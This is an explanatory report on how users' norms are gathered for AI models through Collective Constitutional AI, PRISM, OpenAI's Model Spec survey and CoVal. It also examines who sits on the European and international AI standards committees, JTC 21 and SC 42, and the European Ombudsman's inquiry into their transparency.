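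In *Mind The Gap*, Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) asked designers about these levels, first in a questionnaire and then in interviews. They counted developers, operators and people who buy systems for organisations as designers. Participants thought transparency was important but hard to achieve. They welcomed help, but many did not find the standard's recommendations particularly appropriate. The researchers used a late draft of the standard in 2021, before ChatGPT, but they report no significant differences from the final text that would affect their work.

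The study did not ask users, so it cannot show whether explanations at level 5 would serve them better than those at level 1. There is some reason to doubt that they would, because all the levels concern how a system works or behaves, while the respondents to Benk and colleagues' survey much preferred information about how their data are handled. A company could go from level 1 to level 5 without telling users how long it keeps their conversations. Schor and colleagues also cite research in which too much information eroded trust, and they call for standards bodies, designers and users to work together more closely.

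### Why users need intermediaries anyway

The main objection to this remedy is that clearer information can make people trust a system more without making it more trustworthy, and the evidence on labels supports it. Clearer information also doesn't close the participation gap, because users still have no influence over the content of a standard.

Defenders of labels can reply, in the spirit of Knowles and Richards, that nobody can verify everything. People already rely on other people's checks when they take medicines and board aircraft. Scharowski and colleagues call certifiers "trust surrogates" because users trust the certifier instead of assessing the AI themselves. Users have no real alternative for credence criteria, which they cannot check themselves.

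This is a good argument for inspectors, but it does not show that explaining standards better would be enough. An inspector who can refuse or withdraw a label gives companies a reason to improve their products. Under the Swiss scheme, a company has to fix any problems the auditors find before it gets the label. That partly answers the objection, because the system changes as well as the user's opinion of it. But the scheme is voluntary, and the label lasts three years, with two audits in that time. AI companies often replace their models much sooner, so a chatbot label would probably need a fresh audit with each major update.

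The reply is less convincing about users' influence. Experts chose the 35 Swiss criteria. They started from a study of what users think about digital trust, but only 55 per cent of the people surveyed by Scharowski and colleagues agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI. Some interviewees wanted to know how often an AI is right, and feared that a label without this information could lead to "blind trust". They could tell the researchers this, but experts would still decide whether to add accuracy to the criteria.

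## How can users' norms be turned into rules for a model?

Bottom-up elicitation gives users a more direct role than a label designed by experts does, because the rules are based on users' own accounts and choices. Benk and colleagues produced only a list of criteria, but other researchers have trained a language model on rules that members of the public wrote, and OpenAI has changed its rulebook after surveying the public.

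### Why start with users?

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, argue that the people a system harms most are well placed to recognise the harm. Whether an answer is toxic or biased also depends partly on context and on who is reading, so a small team of developers will miss some problems. The interviews by Benk and colleagues fit this argument, since few engineers would have listed truthfulness under accountability.

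Elicitation also gives some meaning to broad words such as "helpful" and "harmless". Someone always has to decide what they mean, even if nobody notices. In the standard method of training a chatbot to behave well, paid workers choose between a model's answers, and the company trains the model to give the kind they prefer. *Editorial Alignment* (Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues, 2026) points out that Anthropic's researchers mostly let such workers interpret the two words as they saw fit, and calls the result "aggregated intuition". A written list of principles is easier to argue about. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal commentary, makes this point in favour of Constitutional AI, a method in which a company trains its model on such a list.

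Proponents also think a fair procedure makes rules more legitimate. Huang and colleagues follow the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who thinks developers should look for principles that people widely consider fair rather than the one true moral theory. People may accept a principle they disagree with if the process that produced it gave nobody an arbitrary advantage. A poll in which everyone can propose rules and every vote counts equally might meet this condition, but it loses much of its legitimacy if the organiser can choose afterwards which results to use.

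### From 1,127 statements to a constitution

Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran the Collective Constitutional AI experiment in 2023. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not match them by race. Huang and colleagues screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot study without this filter had produced poor data. This also excluded some people who are affected by language models but don't use them.

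Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organisers wrote the first 21 statements, basing seven of them on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. They read one another's statements but did not discuss them, so they deliberated only in a weak sense.

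Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and irrelevant statements, which left 275. Irrelevant statements included those that a constitution could not put into effect. For example, the organisers removed the statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model could not report anything. The same rule would have excluded a demand that the company delete users' conversations.

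To choose among the 275 statements, the organisers used a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, one nearly twice as large as the other. The score for a statement is the estimated share of one group that agrees with it, multiplied by the share of the other:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

If 95 per cent of the larger group and 60 per cent of the smaller group agree, the score is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. The cut-off was 0.723, so this statement would fail, although about 83 per cent of all participants agreed with it. The process was much stricter than a simple majority vote, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes it as a kind of majority rule.

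The score protects only people who vote alike. Learners of English, for instance, are probably spread across both groups, so a statement could pass even if most of them objected. The smaller group could also block a rule that the larger one wanted, but could not get its own rule adopted without the larger group's support.

Huang and colleagues, not the public, chose the cut-off. They counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas, because they thought training was more likely to work with a list of similar length. The median statement scored 0.70, just below the cut-off. If the votes were spread evenly, each statement received about 139, and a score near the cut-off would have a margin of error of about 0.1. With a different thousand participants, quite a few principles might have been different.

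Finally, the organisers merged similar statements and reworded them to suit the training method. In Constitutional AI, a model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the one that fits a principle better, and these choices are used in training. "AI should be respectful" therefore became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Some of the criteria users care about don't fit this format. For instance, nobody can judge whether output is equal across users by comparing two answers to one user. The public constitution includes a principle favouring responses that are easy to understand, which might help learners of English, but it would not stop the model from giving fluent speakers better answers.

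### What the public's version changed

The public constitution and Anthropic's shared roughly half their concepts. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, including for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe what a model should do, while Anthropic's more often described what to avoid.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public model was less biased in all nine categories of a social bias test, which uses questions that the given facts don't answer to check whether a model relies on stereotypes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the emphasis on accessibility may explain the comparatively large improvement for disability. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful. They seem to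 have found Anthropic's version slightly more harmless, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53 per cent of comparisons, although the paper labels this score inconsistently.

The models also differed in what they refused to answer. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. The public model seems to have declined political opinion questions more often, which made its answers slightly less similar to those of Americans across the political spectrum, by two to three percentage points. A representative sample of the public could produce a model that was less representative of the public's opinions because people can hold strong political views and still want a chatbot to keep out of politics.

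Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the public model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write constitutions, noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely models follow specific principles. The public constitution also had no rule for conflicts between its principles, so the model had to resolve them itself.

The public model was a research project, but Anthropic used one result in a product. The company reported in its March 2024 model card for Claude 3 that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights, taken from this research.

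In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document, which Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes as a thorough explanation of the company's intentions and the reasons for them. The document itself, *Claude's Constitution*, credits "many people at Anthropic and beyond" and several Claude models. It is written primarily for Claude, and Anthropic chose precision over accessibility. An ordinary person could quickly propose a new line for the old list, but would find it much harder to amend this document.

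Anthropic has continued to ask users what they want. In March 2026 it published a study of the hopes and fears of nearly 81,000 Claude users, who came from 159 countries according to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). The team responsible says on its *Societal Impacts* page that it uses its research to change Claude's behaviour. The connection between users' answers and Claude's behaviour is looser than in 2023, when anyone could trace a principle back to the statements and votes behind it.

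### Focus groups and preference data

A national vote can overlook people who are few in number or spread across both voting groups. Researchers can hear from these people by asking them separately. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held group discussions with four historically underrepresented communities in the United States. Participants talked about actual answers from language models, and the researchers drew out the norms behind their reactions. They concluded that such discussions can reveal norms that people hold but don't usually state. Schlicker and colleagues concede that people may be unable to list their own standards, a problem this method addresses. But the method is slow, and researchers still have to decide which rule a conversation supports.

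*The PRISM alignment dataset*, also from 2024, takes the opposite approach and records individual reactions on a large scale. It surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries about themselves and their preferences, and 1,396 of them then had live conversations with language models and rated the answers. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models, or about six per person. Since it links each rating to the rater's profile, a researcher can check whether, say, older and younger people want different things from the same model.

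PRISM does not produce rules. A developer can train a model on the ratings so that it favours the kinds of answers people rated highly, but participants never see a principle they could dispute. Enni and colleagues criticise this form of participation as mere "sourcing", in which developers collect people's reactions and combine them statistically without giving those people a say in how to interpret the result.

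Preference data have another weakness. A later paper, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, reports that the answers a model gives people to compare tend to be too similar to reveal the main ways in which values differ around the world. If all the answers to a question about caring for elderly parents assume that adult children live apart from them, nobody can express a preference for living together. The researchers therefore prompted models to give deliberately different answers, and collected 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries.

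### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI used public input to revise rules already in force in its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. Some of these rules are fixed, while others are defaults that developers or users can change. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), the company said it had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people and wanted much broader public input in future.

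OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes the whole process, from recruiting participants to changing the rules. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part. About a third lived in the United States, and the rest lived in countries including Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, Chile, India, Kenya and Japan. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

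OpenAI gave each participant five to 20 invented requests on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. Each request came with four possible answers, most of which OpenAI had generated to reflect different opinions. Without being asked to read the Spec, participants ranked the answers, explained their ranking, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer.

OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with this model about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was especially high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Most of the disagreements were about what a model may say in political, sexual or graphic content and in criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

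The 80 per cent figure probably overstates how well the Spec itself matches public opinion. The Spec is vague in places, so the model had to interpret it, and OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation. Where the text was unclear, the model may have chosen what people tend to like. OpenAI also selected the requests, and a different selection could have produced a higher or lower figure.

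OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into rules. In one, a language model looked for patterns, proposed changes to the Spec and tested whether they increased agreement with participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a language model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. No researcher could read the responses of a million people, but the researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, such as that participants in one conversation would probably want the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the researcher inferred from their responses.

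OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports what it decided on the main disputes. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the topic. Participants also supported political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI kept its restrictions because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. They supported erotica for consenting adults too, but OpenAI postponed that decision pending more research and product development.

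OpenAI's argument on political targeting is reasonable. A single tailored message can look harmless to someone ranking four answers, even though millions of them might distort an election. But the argument also counts against the survey, because participants judged each answer in isolation. OpenAI could have explained the risk to them and asked again, and some would probably have changed their minds. It also did not show participants its final proposals, and it acknowledges that it may have misread what they wanted.

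The outcome also reflects OpenAI's stated general rule that the more authority a part of the Spec has, the less likely public input is to change it. The public therefore has the most influence over defaults, which users can often change themselves anyway.

### From rankings to reasons

A ranking shows which answer people prefer but not why. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) returned to the criteria that participants had rated or written in the 2025 study. They rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). After cleaning, the data contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. OpenAI published the full set and a shorter version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each request.

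One request came from an imaginary manager who thought women were too emotional for leadership and wanted to know how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants wanted the chatbot to warn him about the legal risks and not to repeat the stereotype. Some criteria required a clear moral objection to discrimination, while others required a neutral tone that doesn't scold the user. Under the short version, the chatbot should warn about the law, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women in leadership and not encourage men-only advertising. The short version omits both the moral objection and the neutral tone.

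Developers can use the short version more easily, since one answer can meet all its criteria, but it leaves out some of the disagreement. Hitzig and colleagues say that the short version often reflects the biases of the dominant views among participants. Someone who wanted to know how far people disagree about moral lectures from chatbots would need the full version.

To check whether the criteria capture what people want, Hitzig and colleagues used them to score new answers to 140 of the requests. They asked 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before, to rank these answers. People preferred the answer with the higher score a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The scores matched the group's average ranking on about 75 per cent of pairs. The criteria thus predict a group's average preferences fairly well, but any one person's rather poorly.

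OpenAI's GPT-5 models generally met about two of the four criteria in the short version. This is compatible with 80 per cent agreement with the Spec, because a person and the Spec can agree on which of four answers is best even if that answer leaves out half of what the person wanted. Hitzig and colleagues also warn that a higher score isn't always better, because some criteria are specific to the participants or conflict with other principles, such as safety.

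CoVal, a dataset and diagnostic tool, did not itself change any rules. OpenAI still makes decisions about the Spec internally. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), any employee can propose changes, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. OpenAI says that public feedback has led to many changes since 2024 and lists it as a regular source of updates, alongside internal testing, policy changes and new products.

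In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents them as a way to help models use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also added some defaults but dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. Anthropic had made a broadly similar change in January.

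This makes engineering sense because no list can cover every situation, but it also makes public input harder to trace. Anyone can check whether a rule on political content that a thousand people asked for is in the next edition. But if they ask for more "care", the word's meaning will depend on the company and its training methods, and Yeung and colleagues' complaint about empty vessels applies again.

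### When the users are experts

Enni and colleagues worked with a Nordic online encyclopedia that was designing an interface based on a language model. Its editors would depend on the model, but they were also experts in its intended task, presenting reliable knowledge to the public. The researchers wanted the editors to set the rules because readers trust the encyclopedia largely for its editorial work, and because language models threaten to take over that work.

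The study centred on two workshops. In the first, editors explored how AI might change the way people receive knowledge. Before the second, each editor worked alone with text generated by a language model, which the group then discussed. The researchers gave editors text to correct before the discussion because much of an editor's skill is tacit. An experienced editor may see at once that a paragraph is wrong for an encyclopedia without being able to state the principle it breaks. When asked to describe their standards in the abstract, editors tend to cite official policy or justify their judgments after the fact.

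The editors' judgements went into an "editorial standard", a document that sets out the conditions the model's output is meant to meet. The editorial team can revise it as the system and their own practice change. It is closer to OpenAI's Model Spec than to a technical standard, except that the people who work under it helped to write it.

This is a stronger form of participation than a survey, but it would be hard to copy for a general chatbot. The encyclopedia's editors are a small group of colleagues who share a profession and are accountable for the result, while chatbot users have nothing like this in common. In Collins and Evans' terms, the editors are experts in editing, so their success would not show that lay users could write a similar document. The editors might also misjudge the interests of the encyclopedia's readers, who are a separate group. The institution also has limited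 control because a technology company has already trained the underlying model to behave in certain ways.

For a general chatbot, it may be more realistic to divide the work between the public and experts. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) proposes combining "public will" with "expert intelligence". If a chatbot gives medical advice, for instance, the public could decide how cautious it should be with worried patients, and doctors could write rules to achieve this. The interpretation gap would return if the doctors misunderstood what the public wanted, so the public would have to see the resulting answers before the rules took effect.

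### Who decides what is adopted?

The methods differ most in what happens after participants have given their views.

| Method | Who is asked | Do they deliberate? | What comes out | Who decides what is adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | 1,002 US adults | Barely: they vote on one another's statements | A constitution and a research model trained on it | A voting formula, within limits the organisers set; Anthropic for its products |
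| STELA (2024) | Four underrepresented US communities | Yes, in groups | Norms and the reasons behind them | Any developer who chooses to use them |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 people from 75 countries | No | Ratings linked to personal profiles | Any developer who trains on the data |
| OpenAI's Model Spec survey (2025) | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | No | Proposed rule changes | OpenAI's internal review |
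| CoVal (2026) | The 2025 participants, plus 297 new people to test the results | No | Criteria for judging answers | Any developer who uses them |
| Encyclopedia workshops (2026) | The encyclopedia's editors | Yes | An editorial standard for one interface | The editorial team, which can revise it |

Participants had no power to insist on anything, except in the encyclopedia's case. Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) had described the same pattern in *Going public* before any of these exercises took place. They interviewed 12 people, nine of them practitioners at AI companies, in late 2022 and early 2023. Interviewees believed in public participation but found it expensive, scattered across their companies and hard to plan for products with no clear context of use. Some worried about exploiting participants, and companies had no incentive to be open about what they did. Groves and colleagues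 concluded that participation gave the public no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the companies.

Companies have since become more open. OpenAI published its data and stated that it had rejected some requests, so outsiders can at least criticise its decisions. Groves and colleagues use a scheme with five levels of participation, from least to most: informing people, consulting them, involving them, collaborating with them and empowering them to decide. OpenAI's survey belongs under consulting. The Polis vote went somewhat further, because the organisers committed to a formula before they knew exactly which statements it would select. However, they did this for a research model, not for a product with millions of users.

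The results of all these exercises went into company rules, research datasets or, in the encyclopedia's case, one institution's guidelines. None of the exercises was designed to produce technical standards, but a standards committee could still use some of the results, especially those from CoVal. Its criteria often describe something a tester can look for in an answer, such as a warning about the legal penalties for discrimination. A norm such as "Be respectful" would need far more work before it could serve as a requirement. The committee would also have to generalise CoVal's criteria, because each applies to a single request and a standard can't list every question someone might ask a chatbot.

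These methods shape a model's answers, but users also care about how companies handle their data. Even a company that adopted every result would leave that concern unaddressed, because a principle for choosing between two answers can't make a company delete a conversation. For data handling, users depend on the company's other policies, the law and the people who write the technical standards for data protection and quality management.

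## Who sits on the committees that write AI standards?

It is hard to find out who writes these standards. In Europe, most of the writers work in JTC 21, a committee with five working groups. CEN and CENELEC do not publish the committee's membership. Members can look one another up on an internal platform, but the European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that the platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. A Microsoft engineer and a children's rights campaigner could therefore both be listed only as Irish experts.

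Two attempts to count the members by the interests they represent found opposite majorities. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that follows business lobbying in Brussels, found that corporations and consultancies made up 55 per cent of the members it could identify. According to the Commission, a questionnaire launched two months later found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half.

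### Two counts of the same committee

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". It counted people who mentioned the committee on their profiles or whom other users' posts clearly described as involved, and added a few from sources such as conference biographies. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for corporations, 24 for consultancies, 23 in academia or think tanks (16 per cent) and 13 in civil society (9 per cent). The other 29, about a fifth, fell outside these categories.

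The group acknowledges that its list is incomplete and that it could not confirm everyone's membership, although several insiders thought the list looked accurate. The search may have found a larger share of the consultants than of the civil servants, because consultants need to advertise their expertise and so have a reason to publicize a seat on JTC 21. The group itself sees no reason to think that some kinds of member are more likely than others to mention the committee online.

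The members the search missed could change the result, but only if they were quite different from those it found. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the search missed 57, and corporations and consultancies would fall below half of the whole committee only if they employed at most 21 of those 57, or 37 per cent. The Commission accepted at the time that industry "still represents the majority of participants", though it admitted that it had no official figures.

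JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched the questionnaire on 14 March 2025. It covered members' nationality and gender and the interests they represent, so members presumably classified themselves. The results are on the internal platform, which outsiders cannot open. The Commission gave the Ombudsman only the combined share of the four groups, not the size of each group or the number of people who answered.

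Both counts could be accurate and differ only in how they classify consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants as industry, but a self-employed consultant filling in a questionnaire might well choose "independent". Corporations alone account for 38 per cent of the 143 people. If half of the 24 consultants had called themselves independent, the groups outside industry would have come to 77 people, or 54 per cent, which is also "more than half".

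Some of the consultants on JTC 21 may represent only themselves, but outsiders cannot tell which. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people on the committee. People involved in the process told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies hire consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office. Consultants do not have to declare their clients publicly, and in JTC 21 meetings participants learn only each other's names and countries.

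Uneven response rates could also have produced the second result. Suppose 110 of 200 members worked for industry and 90 did not. Inclusiveness probably interests those outside industry more, so 60 per cent of them might answer a questionnaire about it, compared with 40 per cent of those in industry. That would give 54 responses from outside industry and 44 from within it. Industry would then look like a minority, at 45 per cent of respondents, although it held 55 per cent of the seats.

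Industry and its consultants hold somewhere around half of the seats, but the evidence is too weak to show whether they hold more or less than half. The Commission has no statistics on members' interests and could not easily compile them, because the list of members omits their employers. Even a complete list of employers would not identify the consultants' clients.

Neither count has a category for lay users. Academics and civil servants may care a great deal about lay users but have no mandate to speak for them. Civil society organisations come closer to having one, but the questionnaire does not show that there are many such organisations, because the Commission reported their share only combined with that of three other groups.

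### Seats and influence

Committee members have more influence at some stages than at others. Experts in the working groups draft the text and speak for themselves and their employers. National delegations make the strategic decisions at JTC 21's plenary meetings, and the national standards bodies vote on drafts. Each national body first agrees its position with a "mirror committee" of its own members, so an organisation gains a good deal of influence by having people on these committees in several countries.

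A few national bodies publish the membership of their mirror committees. Corporate Europe Observatory examined three of these lists, which are better evidence than LinkedIn profiles.

| Committee | Industry | Academics and researchers | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (143 people identified) | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France | More than half | 18% | 4% |
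| United Kingdom (89 members) | More than half | About 20% | 2% |
| Netherlands (52 members) | 58% | Not given | Fewer organisations than there are branches of Philips |

These three countries may not be typical of all 34. But if other mirror committees look like theirs, civil society is weaker in the committees that decide how countries vote than in the working groups that draft the text.

The same investigation also concluded that Big Tech dominates the process, but the headcount supports this much less strongly. Nearly a quarter of the 54 corporate representatives, or about 13 people, worked for American companies, the same number as represented civil society. More than half came from European companies. The largest companies can each send several people. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei had four each, while most European companies had one.

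The case that companies dominate the committees therefore rests mainly on interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standardisation. One described experts from seven countries raising their hands to voice very similar opinions, which looks like consensus until "you realise they all have the same line manager." Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen an expert defend a comment by someone from another country who worked for the same company. An officer on one national AI committee said about twenty people follow the work there and at most five write the standards. If that is common, one employee whose company pays her to work on standards full time may have more influence than ten members who rarely attend.

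Companies can also influence a draft before anyone discusses it. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, explained that drafting often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on testing for bias, for example, can submit it. If the group adopts something similar, the company will find the standard easy to meet. A consumer organisation is unlikely to have such a policy to submit.

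Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. In February 2024 the Irish standards body and Microsoft hosted a JTC 21 plenary at the company's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the plenary in Turin that November. The European Commission responded that the host country's standards body chooses the venue, and that the meeting after Dublin took place at a university in Bath. Heads of delegation must present the position their national committee has agreed, but they have some discretion in how they do so. One JTC 21 expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it is possible to abstain "in a way that gets everyone else to object".

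Many of these interviewees were anonymous, and the organisation that chose them campaigns against corporate influence, so their stories may not be representative. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, spoke on the record and agreed that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit participants. He also said that many stakeholders prefer standards that describe best practice to ones with enforceable requirements. Civil society experts said they were very active in the working groups and were improving the protection of fundamental rights. This is plausible, since a group that works by consensus has to deal with a determined objector even if she is outnumbered.

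### What keeps other people out

In 2023, when work on standards for the AI Act was beginning, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, interviewed experts about participation in AI standard-setting. The experts described four main barriers: the time required, the cost, the opacity of the process and the dominance of industry. Later accounts from inside JTC 21 illustrate how each barrier affects small organisations.

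Participants need time both to learn the procedure and to keep up with it. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, the trade union confederation, said that attending the meetings and bringing together everyone's comments was a full-time job. An expert from another non-profit waited nine months for access to the documents, then sat opposite people who had worked on standards for twenty years.

Many national standards bodies charge a membership fee, and experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels as well. A multinational company can easily afford this. As the Commission has pointed out, any interested individual can register with their national body and ask to take part, but someone whose only qualification is using a chatbot every day would have to spend a good deal of their own money and time to do so.

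Opacity hides committee members' names from journalists, and it also stops consumer representatives from consulting users about drafts. Because working documents are confidential, a representative who is unsure what people would regard as a fair answer from a chatbot can't show the draft clause to a few hundred of them and ask. She has to rely on her own judgement until the public enquiry, when the text is nearly finished. This may contribute more to the interpretation gap than the other three barriers, because it separates even the users' own representatives from users.

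Industry's dominance makes the other barriers worse. When most participants are paid to attend, the committee can meet often and circulate long drafts without losing many people, but volunteers fall behind.

The first change since 2023 is in who attends. In its 2025 response, the Commission said that clearly more experts from civil society, especially in law and fundamental rights, were involved than in work on other product safety rules. They came from organisations such as 5Rights, which works on children's rights online, and Equinet, a network of public equality bodies. By early 2026, the consumer body ANEC had experts in every working group, and a body representing small businesses was leading the group on risk and quality management. EU grants pay for part of this, and JTC 21's inclusiveness task group has proposed further measures.

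The committee has also become slightly more open. In the autumn of 2024 Hallensleben published an overview of several dozen standards in progress, a step he described as highly unusual for a standards committee. JTC 21 has a public website and a newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC described it to the Ombudsman. Minutes and lists of participants are still not public.

The time and money needed to take part seem to have changed least. The Commission's evaluation of European standardisation, published in June 2025, found that EU funding mostly offsets the costs of the four organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment. But they still had difficulty with long procedures, the expense of taking part, how standards bodies are governed and a shortage of people with the right skills. Organisations without this funding presumably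 find it even harder.

The Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 law behind these arrangements, as Adach reported in October for OpenForum Europe (*Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). OpenForum Europe welcomed the proposal.

### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory also asked the Commission, on 12 May 2025, for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. On 16 July, before the Commission had answered, it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The Commission replied on 28 August that its department responsible for AI held no documents showing the experts' affiliations and did not receive agendas or minutes directly.

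Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the public is entitled to know who drafts harmonised standards because the Court of Justice treats them as part of EU law. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, make consultants disclose their clients, and improve the balance of interests. It proposed using the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, which advise on policy and new legislation, as a model.

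The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025, and *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025) announced it four days later. Her letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contained 13 questions. She wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights, as well as technical choices. The Commission had earlier said it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it, which seemed to her hard to reconcile with the Court's ruling that the Commission must monitor their work in detail. She asked to inspect documents including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations.

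The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that it now recognised its central role before, during and after the drafting. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. In February 2025 about a dozen officials had reviewed all the draft standards and found problems, such as in how detailed the technical requirements were. CEN and CENELEC had to report to the Commission every six months, including on what they had done to secure balanced participation.

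The Commission defended industry's role in JTC 21 as "central". It argued that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes highly technical people with industry experience. Private companies are also the main users of harmonised standards, because following them gives the companies legal certainty. The Commission therefore considered it reasonable for industry to participate actively. It did not mention the public, whom the AI Act is meant to protect, in this part of its argument, although it also called inclusiveness a key priority.

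It rejected the rules for expert groups as unsuitable. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and a company that sells AI systems could not truthfully declare this about AI standards. The rule would remove much of the committee's technical knowledge.

This is a good reason not to bar people with a stake in the outcome, because a committee without them might easily write tests that no engineer could carry out. But it doesn't justify keeping their employers secret, since publishing that list would exclude nobody. A few national standards bodies already publish who sits on their AI committees.

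In January 2025 the Commission justified its secrecy by citing copyright and the protection of personal data. In 2026 it added that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that the effect on their business model of disclosing who belongs to JTC 21 "would have to be assessed". Standards bodies sell their standards, so free access to late drafts could plausibly reduce their sales, but it is much harder to see how a list of employers would.

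In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitors the work and what it does to make the process inclusive, but important questions about transparency remained. In its 2024 ruling on finished standards, the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. Anjinho therefore asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies.

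She issued her decision on 25 November 2026. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to increase civil society participation. She still stressed that transparency is important in any procedure for designing measures that play a key role in carrying out EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and suggested several ways to do so.

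Corporate Europe Observatory lost on the formal question but won some support on one of its main concerns. The decision does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced, because the inquiry examined the Commission's conduct, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside the Ombudsman's authority. The Ombudsman also cannot force the Commission to follow suggestions. If the Commission does follow them and the standards bodies agree to publish affiliations, outsiders could check the two counts. They still would not know how many of the consultants belong with industry unless the consultants' clients were also disclosed.

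### The international committee

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 were highly similar to texts from ISO and IEC, whose AI committee is SC 42. Seven of the international texts had a named editor, and six of those editors were company representatives, including two from Microsoft and one from IBM. SC 42's members therefore also have some influence on European standards.

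Industry seems to be stronger in SC 42, the international committee, than in JTC 21. When Corporate Europe Observatory published its investigation, a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42. Employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups, and a consultant who had spent 17 years at Microsoft led another. People who had worked in both committees called JTC 21 more diverse and described the international level as almost exclusively Big Tech. The most recent figures Corporate Europe Observatory could find on participation in ISO date from 2004 and cover its work in general. Industry and consultants together made up half of the participants, academics and researchers less than a tenth, and non-governmental organisations 3 per cent.

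The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the Commission ruled out for the AI Act, suggests that a committee's membership can affect the content of its standards. An expert who sits on both SC 42 and JTC 21 said American technology companies had pushed hard for its use in Europe. The disagreement delayed work on the European quality management standard by more than a year. The same expert said that ISO's concept of risk would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit, and that nobody in SC 42 had challenged it until JTC 21 examined it. A committee with more lawyers and consumer representatives might have objected sooner. A simpler explanation is that SC 42 was writing guidance for managers and had no reason to ask whether its definition would suit a law on fundamental rights.

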